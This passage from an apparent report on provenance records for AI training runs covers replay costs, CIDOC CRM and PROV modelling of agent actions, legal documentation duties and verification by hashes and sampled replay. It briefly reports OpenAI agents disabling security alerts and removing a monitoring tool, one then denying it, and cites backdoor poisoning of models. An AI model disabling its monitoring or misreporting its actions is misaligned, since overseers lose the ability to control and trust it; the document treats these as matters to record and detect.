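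*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a language model benefits from training on artificial data first. In a model with 3 billion weights, the effect on each category of practical task had the same direction across all three seeds. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. The same runs therefore support a conclusion about practical tasks but not about grammar, so a record should attach this grade to a finding rather than to a run.

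A bitwise replay would not have revealed the problem with the grammar test, because it would reuse the original seed and give the same +0.9 every time. Conversely, a run that nobody can replay may still support a conclusion that holds for many seeds.

Cost makes a full rerun of a frontier model unrealistic in practice. DeepSeek-V4's largest model uses 49 billion of its weights for each token, so the usual approximation for the computation in its pre-training gives

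C ≈ 6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

A GPU with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second might achieve 40% of that, about what Donaghy and colleagues measured for ordinary software on one machine. The rerun would then take 6.7 million GPU-hours, or about 96 years on a machine with eight GPUs. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $13.5 million. With Open-1B's slowdown, the cost would be $70–92 million, and later training would add to it.

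A large developer could pay to replay a training run, but a successful replay would only produce a file the developer already had. Few outsiders could afford one. Measuring the normal spread between runs would cost more than one ordinary rerun because it would take several, although it requires fewer exact details in the record than a replay does.

Replaying part of a run is much more practical, and it can also be used to check a developer's claims. For most of its training, Open-1B took about 28 seconds per step on 48 GPUs, so one GPU working at the same speed would need about 22 minutes per step. The developers published a checkpoint for every 100th step. Repeating the last step before the next checkpoint would require replaying all 100, which would take one GPU about 37 hours. The time needed to repeat a given step therefore depends largely on how often the developer saves full checkpoints.

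## Who carried out the work: people, organisations and AI agents

A replay can confirm that a configuration file leads to particular weights, but it can't show who chose the settings. It isn't always a person, because AI agents now do some of the work on training runs. These are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as editing a file or starting a job. The three standards differ on whether a program can be recorded as having carried out an action.

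### Who can act

Bekiari and colleagues limit actors in CIDOC CRM to people and groups of people. In two of their invented examples, a dog breaks a champagne glass and a tile falls from a roof. These are events but not activities, because no actor carried them out intentionally. The destruction of Nineveh is both an event and an activity. Every activity has at least one actor, even if nobody now knows who it was.

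A machine event in CRMdig is a kind of activity that a person starts, so software doesn't qualify as its actor. In 2011, Doerr and Theodoridou held that this person is responsible for the event and owns its products. Doerr and colleagues' definition in version 5.0 mentions neither responsibility nor ownership. This suits training runs better, since an engineer who starts a job seldom owns the weights.

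CRMdig's allowance for a delayed start clearly covers a job that waits in a queue overnight. It fits less well when an engineer gives a general instruction in the evening and the software selects what to start.

In PROV, running software can be an agent. W3C gives the example of a grammar checker used to prepare a document. An agent can also be an entity, so a record can include the agent's own history. For an AI agent, that means its weights and how a developer trained them.

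Unlike CIDOC CRM, PROV also has a relation for delegation, in which one agent acts on behalf of another and the agent it represents keeps some responsibility for the outcome. In W3C's example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a head of department, who acts for the university. All of them are responsible in some way, but PROV does not specify "who bears responsibility and to what degree". A delegation record is not proof that anyone asked for the work, because W3C allows a delegate to assign itself the authority and counts altruistic initiative as delegation.

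PROV therefore describes what an AI agent did more accurately. But a PROV record can be valid even if it links an activity to a software agent and no person. CIDOC CRM is better at keeping a person in the record, though the record sometimes credits that person with a choice they didn't make.

### What agents do in a training run

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) studies how the company's researchers use coding agents. It estimates that the agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

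eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over a six-month period, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was only a small part of what the agents did. A record that names only one person or program for each task would therefore be incomplete for most of the longer successful tasks.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Nobody can consider every action that this much money buys, so a researcher's name on the record of an action is weak evidence that they knew about it.

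The table applies the standards to four common jobs. The mapping is new, like the earlier one for training steps.

| Job | CIDOC CRM and CRMdig | PROV |
|---|---|---|
| Writing training code | D7 that creates a D14 Software for the engineer | Activity associated with a software agent |
| Generating training data | D7 that uses the generating model as software | Activity that uses the model, with the model as agent if it selects its own actions |
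| Grading answers | D7 with the grading criteria as an input | Activity with the criteria as the agent's plan |
| Watching a run | D7 that creates a log | Activity that generates a log |

A model that generates or grades data should always be recorded as something the activity used, even if it is also recorded as the agent. A PROV search that follows only usage and generation would miss a model recorded solely as an agent, along with any hidden preference the model passed on.

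A record of grading should include who wrote the criteria. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic described in 2022, a model compares answers against written principles, and its choices replace human ratings of harmlessness. The model selects the better answer each time by a standard that people set. In CIDOC CRM, writing the principles would be a separate activity with its own authors, and P33 "used specific technique" would link each round of grading to those principles.

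Monitoring a run needs its own entry because a missed fault leaves no other trace. At a 79% success rate, about one monitoring task in five fails. If someone later finds a corrupted checkpoint, the entry shows which agent was monitoring the run at the time.

### A change made overnight

In this invented example, an engineer tells an agent at 18:00 to "keep the run stable overnight". The loss jumps at 02:10, and the agent halves the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00015. At 09:00 the team lead looks at the change and accepts it. In CIDOC CRM and CRMdig terms:

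```
:instructing  is a                           E65 Creation
:instructing  P14 carried out by             :engineer
:instructing  P94 has created                :instruction
:change       is a                           D7 Digital Machine Event
:change       P14 carried out by             :engineer
:change       L23 used software or firmware  :opsAgentV3
:change       L10 had input                  :instruction
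:change       L10 had input                  :configA
:change       L11 had output                 :configB
:change       P17 was motivated by           :lossJump
:review       is a                           E13 Attribute Assignment
:review       P14 carried out by             :teamLead
:review       P140 assigned attribute to     :change
:review       P141 assigned                  "accepted"
```

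The agent selected the new learning rate at 02:10, when the engineer was probably asleep. Read literally, though, the record attributes the change to the engineer. The compiler can correct this by entering "gave the instruction" as the engineer's role on the P14 link and adding a P16 link to the agent with the mode of use "selected the new setting". But the compiler has to make up both terms, and another company might choose different ones.

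Recording the change as a plain event, like the dog and the glass, would avoid crediting the engineer with it. The engineer could still appear as a participant through P11, but the record would lose any statement of who was responsible (P14), the link to the agent as a tool (P16) and the motive (P17), because those three properties apply only to activities.

The PROV version is:

```
agent(ex:opsAgentV3, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
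agent(ex:engineer, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
agent(ex:teamLead, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
entity(ex:instruction, [prov:type='prov:Plan'])
entity(ex:configA, [ex:learningRate="0.0003"])
entity(ex:configB, [ex:learningRate="0.00015"])
entity(ex:approval, [ex:decision="accepted"])
activity(ex:change, 2026-11-12T02:10:00, 2026-11-12T02:14:00)
wasStartedBy(ex:change, ex:lossAlert, -, -)
used(ex:change, ex:configA, -)
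wasGeneratedBy(ex:configB, ex:change, -)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:change, ex:opsAgentV3, ex:instruction)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:opsAgentV3, ex:engineer, ex:change)
activity(ex:review, 2026-11-12T09:00:00, 2026-11-12T09:20:00)
used(ex:review, ex:configB, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:approval, ex:review, -)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:review, ex:teamLead, -)
```

The instruction "keep the run stable" hardly counts as a plan, because it gives a goal but no steps. If the agent wrote down its steps before acting, that text is the plan, and the record should include it as a separate entity derived from the instruction.

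| Question | CIDOC CRM and CRMdig | PROV |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided to halve the rate? | The engineer, unless the compiler adds a role and a mode of use | The agent, though the association doesn't separate choosing a change from carrying it out |
| Who approved it? | The team lead, afterwards | The team lead, afterwards |
| Who answers for it? | The engineer, because P14 implies causal or legal responsibility | The agent and the engineer, in unspecified shares |

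Responsibility for the change depends on employment contracts, company rules and the law, so neither version can settle it. A court would be very unlikely to hold a program responsible because the person compiling the record had entered it as an agent.

The approval came almost seven hours after the change. At about eight seconds per step, the run made roughly 3,000 updates at the new rate before anyone looked. W3C, by contrast, requires a publication request before it publishes a working draft, and it shows how to record this so that auditors can check that staff followed the process. The request is an entity that exists before the publication. A company could handle risky configuration changes in the same way, with the approval as something the change used, so that the agent in the example could not have made the change before the approval existed.

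### Version, instruction, permission and review

Both standards have room for most of the missing facts about the overnight change, but neither requires them. The first is the exact version of the agent, including its weights and standing instructions, because a developer may update an agent without renaming it. If version 3 turned out to have a fault, this query would find the files it wrote or changed, and everything made from them:

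```
:opsAgentV3  ^L23 / L11 / (^L10 / L11)*  ?file
```

It works like the search for a faulty camera. In the example, it would return the new configuration file and every later checkpoint that depended on that file.

The record also needs the full instruction and the task it was meant for. On 3 October 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent had earlier been told not to send messages during a search of Slack, a workplace chat service, and treated that instruction as a reason to suppress the alerts. If the record contained only "do not send messages", the agent would appear to have obeyed.

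Permission is separate from the instruction. The overnight agent's account might be able to change any setting, while company rules reserve the learning rate for senior staff. A reader needs to know both to judge whether the agent exceeded its authority. CIDOC CRM's P75 "possesses" links rights only to actors, so it can't describe a program's access. PROV's delegation has no standard field for the limits of that authority, so whoever compiles the record would have to add one.

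Access also affects who is named in the record. If an agent works through an engineer's account, a capture tool that logs the user, as DLProv does, will record the engineer instead of the agent. The agent should have its own account, or at least a marker that the tool can read.

It is useful to record who reviewed a change, when, and what they looked at. A team lead who compared the two configuration files checked the change more thoroughly than one who read only the agent's summary. An agent's account of its actions can be false. ABC News reports another case, in which an OpenAI agent removed a monitoring tool and then denied it to the user. A PROV record can keep such an account in a bundle attributed to the agent, separate from statements from system logs.

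### Raters and other data workers

People who write example answers, rate a model's output or label harmful text also do part of the work. The event table for Marin 32B includes none of them. Model cards usually name the data and the developer but not these people.

Bekiari and colleagues treat van Eyck's grinding of pigments in 1432 as a separate activity and use P20 "had specific purpose" to link it to the painting of the Ghent Altarpiece. P20 can also link a month of rating to the run segment that used the ratings. If the developer never used them, the correct property is P21 "had general purpose", as it is for setting a trap that catches nothing.

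People may contribute to a part of an AI system other than the language model. In January 2023, *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI through a contractor, Sama, for about $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax. Their labels helped to build a safety filter that OpenAI planned to include in its product for users. A record that covered only the language model's weights would omit these workers.

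Responsibility needs care here as well. If the raters are the only actors in the entry, P14 makes them responsible for judgements that they reached under someone else's guidelines. PROV's delegation can show the chain of employment:

```
wasAssociatedWith(ex:rating, ex:raterTeam, ex:guidelines)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:raterTeam, ex:contractor, ex:rating)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:contractor, ex:developer, ex:rating)
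```

In CIDOC CRM, the compiler can add the developer as a second actor, with the role of commissioning the work, and enter the writing of the guidelines as an earlier activity.

Individual ratings are opinions, so E13 Attribute Assignment suits them well. Long Ouyang and colleagues, who published their work in 2022, hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The contractors whose ratings trained the model agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A data set with one final label per answer would hide this disagreement, but E13 can record every rating. To avoid creating millions of separate entries, a single event can link to a file of ratings with a code for each rater.

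The codes also protect privacy. Ouyang and colleagues thanked many of their raters by name, but people who label violent material may not want a public link to it. CIDOC CRM can record them as an E74 Group, and in PROV a hyphen in place of the agent means that someone unidentified took part. Either is better than leaving the work out. If one team misread the guidelines for a month, a dated entry for that team would help the developer find the affected ratings.

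Even a careful entry may be wrong about who did the work. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. If workers producing training data did the same, the record would list only people, and a search for everything influenced by that model would miss the data.

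## Which facts the record must contain

If the entry for a rating task names no language model, the raters may have used none, or nobody may have asked them. CIDOC CRM allows such gaps everywhere, and historians can work with them, but a regulator usually needs to know why the field is empty.

### One empty field

CIDOC CRM does not specify which facts a record must contain. Bekiari and colleagues warn that designers of data-entry systems also need guidance on what to document and rules for checking entries, which the model does not provide. Since databases should treat every property as optional, a record of a training run could contain only a name and still be valid.

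Under the open-world assumption, a fact missing from a record is unknown, not false. A museum can list the objects it has identified as biological, but it can't assume that none of its other objects are. In an example from Bekiari and colleagues, an object with no recorded owner may have an owner whom nobody has identified or no owner at all, and the data look the same unless someone adds a note. Similarly, a hyphen in place of a plan in PROV can mean that there was no plan or that nobody identified it.

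If the record of a run segment lists no licensed data, the developer may have used none, may have bought a mixed collection without learning what was in it, or may know the sources but have agreed to keep them secret. The person compiling the record may also have forgotten to fill in the field.

A historian loses little by leaving the field empty. The people who knew the answer may be dead, and a compiler might guess if required to enter something. If a contract turns up later, someone can add the source without contradicting the record. But a regulator checking whether a developer had the right to use a text can still ask the developer, who may prefer not to answer. If the rules accept an empty field, developers have the most reason to leave it empty when they have something to hide.

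Bekiari and colleagues treat a statement with no named author as the official view of the institution that maintains the database. But an empty field contains no statement, so nobody is responsible for the gap.

Real disclosures have had gaps of this kind. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores AI companies on how much they publish about their models. It notes that several companies explained for the first time in the previous year's edition that they used no human labour to create training data. Until then, outsiders could easily have assumed that these companies were withholding details of such labour.

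### What the law requires

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document training, testing and evaluation results, and to keep the documentation up to date. The Act's Annex XI sets the minimum contents, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". They include training methods, the reasons for key design choices, the type and provenance of the data, computation, training time and energy use. For models with systemic risk, the documentation must also include information such as evaluation strategies and details of adversarial testing.

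The *Transparency Chapter* is part of the Code of Practice, a voluntary code for meeting these duties. Companies that sign it agree to record at least the information listed in the code's *Model Documentation Form*, though they don't have to use the form itself. They also agree to keep old versions of this documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market. The commitment doesn't cover most free and open-source models unless they have systemic risk.

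Providers must also publish a summary of the training content. One purpose is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The duty covers open-source models too, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025).

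California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own risk management while government bodies check their claims. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

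In the table, the AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and downstream providers are companies that build a model into their own AI systems.

| Document | Who sees it | When it is due |
|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | AI Office on request, and national authorities through it; downstream providers receive a separate selection | When the model goes on the market, then after relevant changes |
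| EU public summary of training content | Everyone | When the model goes on the market; after further training, every six months, or sooner if the new data change the summary materially |
| California safety framework | Everyone | Review at least once a year; material changes within 30 days |
| California transparency report | Everyone | By the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model |
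| California incident report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York safety framework | Everyone | From 1 January 2027, with a review at least once a year |
| New York incident report | The state | Within 72 hours |

The EU documents are much closer to a training record than the others. SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risk, so a developer could comply with it without naming any data source or training stage. Another Californian law, AB 2013, deals with training data and covers some of what SB 53 leaves out. It requires developers to state when they collected their data and when they first used the data sets, which are facts about events.

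### The EU form, field by field

The Model Documentation Form has 36 labelled fields, counting the three measurement methods separately. The table lists each field once. Its last column contains the fields that software could fill in from a complete event record, including its logs and linked files, without anyone writing an answer.

| Part of the form | Facts about the object | Facts about events that a person must describe | Facts that an event record could generate |
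|---|---|---|---|
| General information | Provider's name; model name | | Proof of authenticity, such as a file hash; release date; EU release date; models it derives from |
| Model properties | Architecture; design specifications; types of input; types of output | | Number of weights |
| Distribution | Channels; licence | | |
| Use | Acceptable use policy; intended uses; suitable AI systems; means of integration; required hardware; required software | | |
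| Training process | | Main stages and methods; reasons for key decisions | |
| Data | Scope and main characteristics | How the provider obtained and selected the data; processing methods; checks for unsuitable sources; checks for bias | Type of data; provenance; number of data points |
| Computation and energy | Computation needed to use the model | Three measurement methods | Training time; training computation; training energy |

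That gives 16 facts about the object, nine about events that need a written description, and 11 that software could generate. The form is therefore still mostly a catalogue card, but a provider with a good event record could fill in almost a third of it automatically.

The reverse isn't possible. The provenance field, for instance, has six boxes for broad categories, such as web crawling, user data and synthetic data. If a record gives each data set one of these categories, software can tick the right boxes, but nobody can tell from the ticks which data sets were used. CIDOC CRM's shortcuts, such as "has current owner", have the same limit.

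### Changes during the run

Marin's 32B run is a good test of the form because many of its changes are public. The project would probably be exempt from most of these duties because it publishes its models openly. The table shows where each change would go if the team filled in the form.

| Event | Nearest field | What a reader would probably learn |
|---|---|---|
| Move to a different type of chip at step 21,010 | Training time, which includes days of use for each chip type | That there were two types, but not when or why the team switched |
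| Limit on large updates switched off by accident | None | Nothing |
| Two failed rescue attempts from step 80,000 | None | Nothing, unless the team mentioned them as reasons for adding QK-Norm |
| QK-Norm added at step 80,000 | Reasons for key decisions | The change, if the team considered it a key decision |
| Bison cooldown, later abandoned | None | Nothing |
| Python code added near step 174,000 | Data fields | That the data included code, but not when the team added it |

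A developer could describe all of this in the two fields about the training process, but their recommended lengths are 400 and 200 words, which would leave about 50 words for each of the 12 known segments. The accident is the hardest to fit in, because the form has a place for decisions and nobody decided to switch the limit off.

Bison could also affect the figure for training computation. With the usual approximation of 6 operations per weight per token, the totals are

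Without Bison: 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6.437 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴

With Bison: 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (7.511 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴

The AI Office receives two significant figures, so it could notice the difference, but only if the developer counted Bison, which the Commission's guidelines probably don't require. National authorities receive only the order of magnitude, which is 10²⁴ either way.

The form is better at recording changes after release. It has a version number and a date, and companies that have signed the code must update their documentation when the model changes. But the first version is due only when the model goes on the market, after the pre-training run has ended.

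### Required fields and reasons for gaps

An application profile can add the missing requirements without changing CIDOC CRM. Barzaghi and Peroni (2024) build one in *Cultural Heritage Acquisition and Digitisation Application Profile (CHAD-AP)* by selecting classes and properties from CIDOC CRM, CRMdig and a library model and arranging them in a fixed pattern. In this pattern, an object goes through one digitisation event and then a series of software executions, each with a type, dates, people, tools, an input and an output.

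The worked example is a 16th-century drawing by the naturalist Ulisse Aldrovandi. Alice Bordignon captured it for the University of Bologna on 8 May 2023, using a camera identified in the record. Four software steps followed, ending with an export on 19 May, and each of the five resulting 3D models has its own entry. A profile for training could have the same structure, with run segments replacing the software steps and checkpoints replacing the 3D models.

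The example also contains a small mistake. According to the description, Bordignon used photogrammetry, which builds a 3D model from photographs, but the coded entry has the term for structured light scanning. Making a field compulsory would not have prevented this.

CHAD-AP is written in OWL, a web language for formal models that follows the open-world assumption. If an OWL rule requires every run segment to have a data source and the record has none, the software concludes that an unnamed source exists. It doesn't report an error. To make the field compulsory in practice, the profile needs a language for checking data, such as SHACL, a W3C standard from 2017:

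```
ex:RunSegmentShape  a  sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass  ex:RunSegment ;
    sh:property [ sh:path crmdig:L10_had_input ; sh:minCount 1 ] .
```

Under this rule, a segment with no input fails the check. But the rule is too strict for an honest compiler who doesn't know the answer, so the profile should accept either an answer or a reason for not giving one.

| Entry | Meaning | What should accompany it |
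|---|---|---|
| An answer, including "none" | The developer knows and discloses the fact | Nothing more |
| Unknown | The fact exists, but the developer doesn't have it | Who might have it |
| Withheld | The developer has the fact but doesn't disclose it to this reader | The reason, and who can see it |
| Not applicable | The question doesn't arise | Why not |

The EU form uses "N/A" for several of these. For the models that a model derives from, "N/A" means there are none. For energy, it means the provider can't make an estimate because a supplier hasn't given it the necessary information. For intended uses, it means that stating them would be incompatible with the licence. The energy field also requires the provider to state what kind of information it lacks, which is a good rule that the other fields could copy.

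The other entries also have precedents. Wan and colleagues now generally give a company credit if it says it lacks a fact and names the party that has it, or if it explains that a contract forbids disclosure. Under SB 53, a developer can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from its published documents. It must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the full text for five years.

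In CIDOC CRM, it might seem simplest to enter a dummy file called "withheld" as the segment's input. That would be true as far as it goes, because a withheld source does exist. But a dummy file called "not applicable" would assert that the segment had an input when it had none. An E13 Attribute Assignment avoids the problem by recording the developer's statement about the field:

```
:status12  is a                            E13 Attribute Assignment
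:status12  P14 carried out by              :developer
:status12  P4  has time-span               :march2026
:status12  P140 assigned attribute to      :segment4
:status12  P177 assigned property of type  "disclosure status of licensed data"
:status12  P141 assigned                   "withheld"
:status12  P17 was motivated by            :supplierContract
```

Recording that "in March, the developer stated that it did not know the source" gives the gap a date and someone responsible for it. This statement remains true even if someone later finds the source, whereas "the source is unknown" would become false. It therefore also fits the principle that new knowledge should not invalidate old statements.

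The profile must also specify which events need an entry. *AI Model Passport*, which builds on PROV and several machine-learning vocabularies, collects much of its information automatically. But it covers only the model that developers finally select, because storing details of every training run would create too much overhead. Overhead is a reasonable argument for leaving out hundreds of small trials, but not for leaving out a branch like Bison, which would need about 14 more statements.

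For each run segment, a profile could require the dates, starting weights, exact data files, software, settings, machines, saved outputs and responsible people. It should also require the reason for any change since the previous segment, with "accidental" as a permitted answer, and the outcome, such as "continued", "merged", "released" or "abandoned". Software could then reject a Bison entry with no outcome, though it couldn't detect that someone had left Bison out altogether.

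### Confidentiality

Companies have understandable reasons for keeping many of these facts secret. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure about training data, and that companies may see their computing resources as a competitive advantage. An event record would reveal more than a list of data sources, because it would also show rivals which repairs had failed. Marin's retrospective could save another team from repeating two unsuccessful rescue attempts, but a company that had spent money learning the same lessons might not want to share them.

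Companies currently disclose the least about the facts that a training record needs most. The 13 companies in the 2025 index scored 41 out of 100 on average. They scored 15% on the properties of their data, 26% on computation and 31% on how they acquired data, compared with 69% on the model's release. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used, and such overlap is the kind of fault that affected Bison.

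The average in 2024 was 58, but the fall is weak evidence that companies have become more secretive. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. Seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14 the year before, and companies that submit their own reports tend to score higher. Some companies did stop disclosing information, though. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025.

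IBM scored 95, with full marks for data, computation and the other resources used to build its model. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency depends mostly on how much each company values it. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose a great deal. But a frontier developer could have much more to lose by disclosing as much, since IBM sells mainly to businesses and estimated the total cost of its 8-billion-weight model at only $10 million.

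IBM's figures also support a broad record, because the final pre-training run accounted for only a fifth of the spending. IBM spent $2 million on that run, $2 million on searching for good settings, $4 million on data processing, and $2 million on later training and its experiments.

Separating the rules for keeping a record from the rules for publishing it removes much of the conflict. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue for starting with who needs the information and what they will decide with it. A copyright holder, a downstream provider and an investigator each need only part of the record. The copyright holder needs the data sources, the provider needs to know whether a fault reached the weights it uses, and the investigator may need the failed branches and the reasons for them.

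The EU form already works this way to some extent. If a model has 73 billion weights, the AI Office can obtain that figure, but national authorities and downstream providers see only the range "50B–100B". Everyone who receives information from the form must keep trade secrets confidential. An event record could have similar levels of access, with the full version for the AI Office and a shorter one for the public.

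A public version can reveal sensitive information even when some fields are withheld. If it showed only ten segments marked "abandoned", competitors would know that a run had gone badly. In such cases, the public version could reasonably combine the segments into one event, while the regulator would see them all.

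## How an outsider could check the record

A regulator who can see every segment of a training record, including the abandoned ones, still has only the developer's account of what happened in them. Museums seldom depend so heavily on one source. Historians usually piece together an object's past long afterwards, from marks on the object and from documents that different people wrote for different reasons. The people who listed the Borghese portrait in 1833 had not painted it, and the X-rays of 1933 could have shown that there was no earlier figure under the saint.

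Museum evidence can still come from someone who stands to gain from the answer. In the 1980s and 1990s, the British dealer John Drewe sold modern paintings by John Myatt as works by well-known artists, and planted false papers in the archives of the Tate and the Victoria and Albert Museum to support the attributions. But Myatt had used household emulsion paint, so the paintings contained evidence against the documents.

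The developer trains the model, writes the record and holds nearly all the evidence. It may want to leave a pirated data set, a failed safety test or an expensive mistake out of the record. The finished weights contain some traces of their history, but these are harder to interpret than the traces a conservator finds in paint.

### Whose claim it is

Bekiari and colleagues describe a database as holding the "justified beliefs of its maintainers", not a slice of reality. Every statement in it is someone's opinion, but a record can't name an author for each one, because "this is the curator's opinion" is itself an opinion that would need an author, and so on without end. Statements with no named author therefore count as the maintainers' own. The maintainers use an E13 Attribute Assignment to report someone else's claim, generally without taking a position on whether it is right.

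One example is a small carved figure that an Edinburgh antiques dealer bought in 1964 and entered in a ledger as "Antique Walrus Tusk Warrior Chessman". More than 50 years later, the family showed it to Alexander Kader of Sotheby's, who recognised it as one of the missing Lewis Chessmen. It sold for £735,000 in 2019. If a museum records Kader's judgement as an E13 Attribute Assignment, the museum is responsible for reporting it accurately and Kader for whether it is right. Readers can also consider that Kader worked for an auction house.

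The same rule applies to a regulator that receives a copy of a developer's record. The developer remains the authority behind the copy as long as the regulator stores it unchanged. Once the regulator starts to maintain and update the copy, it becomes responsible for every statement that has no named author, including those it had no means of checking. It would do better to leave the copy unchanged and record its own findings separately.

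A bundle of statements in PROV is also an entity, so the record can state who wrote it. W3C calls this "provenance of provenance". In this invented example, a developer and an auditor disagree about when a segment began:

```
entity(ex:devReport,   [prov:type='prov:Bundle'])
entity(ex:auditReport, [prov:type='prov:Bundle'])
wasAttributedTo(ex:devReport,   ex:developer)
wasAttributedTo(ex:auditReport, ex:auditor)

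bundle ex:devReport
  activity(ex:segment4, 2026-03-02T09:00:00, -)
endBundle
bundle ex:auditReport
  activity(ex:segment4, 2026-02-20T09:00:00, -)
endBundle
```

The difference between the dates matters if the developer signed a data licence on 25 February. The bundles preserve the conflicting dates, but someone still has to find out which one is right.

### Hashes and signatures

Changing even one bit of a file changes its hash, the short code computed from it. To sign a model, a developer hashes each of its files, lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the key's owner signed the list and that the files haven't changed since. A hash is also a good identifier for a digital object in CRMdig, where changing one bit makes a different object.

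Several schemes apply this to AI. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), best known for signed labels on photographs, also has AI guidance that covers models and data sets. A model's signed manifest can list the training data as "ingredients", much as a photograph's manifest lists the pictures an editor combined. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in 2025. Signers can use Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to an account and records it in a public log.

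Supply-chain attestations come closer to an event record. SLSA, a framework for securing software, defines a signed statement that lists a build's output, its parameters, the files it depended on, and its start and finish times. At SLSA's third level, the platform that runs the job signs the statement, and the job's own code can't reach the signing key. To falsify the entry, an engineer would have to compromise the platform, not just edit a log. Such a statement could describe a run segment with few changes. But even at the third level, SLSA requires only a best effort at listing every dependency, so a statement can omit a file and still be valid.

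If Marin's engineers had compared the hash of the outdated GSM8K file on the cluster with the hash of a fresh output, they would have seen the mismatch before the Bison cooldown. A signature alone would not have revealed the problem, because the team would have signed the old file in good faith.

A signature also does not show that a statement is true. A developer can sign a list that leaves out a data set, and the signature will still be valid, just as Drewe's forged papers really were in the archive. C2PA's principles limit its checks to whether claims are well formed, attached to the right file and free from tampering.

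Signatures are more useful if the developer also publishes a hash of its records every week during the run, because it then can't change March's records in October without creating a mismatch. It doesn't need to publish the records themselves. Software can combine the hashes of 937 checkpoints in pairs, then combine the results the same way until one hash remains. To prove later that a checkpoint was included, the developer supplies that checkpoint and about ten other hashes. The developer could still prepare two histories and publish hashes of both, so the log of hashes needs to accept only one entry per week and show every entry.

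### Replaying part of a run

A replay tests whether the recorded inputs really produce the recorded weights. For this purpose the verifier divides the run at every saved checkpoint, so one run segment may contain hundreds of intervals. The procedure, in its general form, is:

1. Before training, the developer commits to hashes of the data, code, settings and random seed.
2. During training, it saves full checkpoints and commits to the hash of each one.
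3. After training, the verifier chooses some intervals at random, in a way the developer can't predict.
4. The developer hands over the starting checkpoint, the batches and the settings for each chosen interval, and the verifier checks their hashes.
5. The verifier repeats the training in that interval and compares the result, w′, with the recorded checkpoint, w.
6. The verifier checks that the first weights follow from the agreed seed and that the last ones match the released model.

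In the fifth step, the verifier can demand identical bits or accept a small distance between the two results:

‖w′ − w‖ ≤ δ

where δ is the tolerance. If there are n intervals and the verifier replays k of them, a single false interval escapes with probability 1 − k/n. With m false intervals, the chance that all of them escape is

C(n − m, k) / C(n, k) ≈ (1 − k/n)^m

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the approximation holds when m is small compared with n. For the invented 70-billion-weight run with 937 checkpoints, the chances of catching at least one false interval are:

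| Intervals replayed | Share of the original computation | 1 false interval | 10 false intervals | 50 false intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 5% | 5% | 40% | 93% |
| 94 | 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99% |
| 469 | 50% | 50% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 890 | 95% | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Sampling therefore tends to catch a developer who invented much of the record but miss one who changed a single interval. Changing one interval may be enough to do harm, since Alexandra Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and a single batch in Marin's run had room for 8,192 sequences. A sensible verifier would sample at random and also replay every interval next to a restart, a change of data or the release.

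The cost is proportional to how much of the training is replayed. Replaying 5% of the pre-training of DeepSeek-V4's largest model would cost roughly $0.7 million on the earlier assumptions, or $3.5–4.6 million with Open-1B's slowdown. A regulator could afford that for a few models a year. Replaying 40 of Open-1B's roughly 810 published intervals would take one GPU about 1,480 hours and cost about $3,000 at $2 an hour.

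### Attacks and repairs

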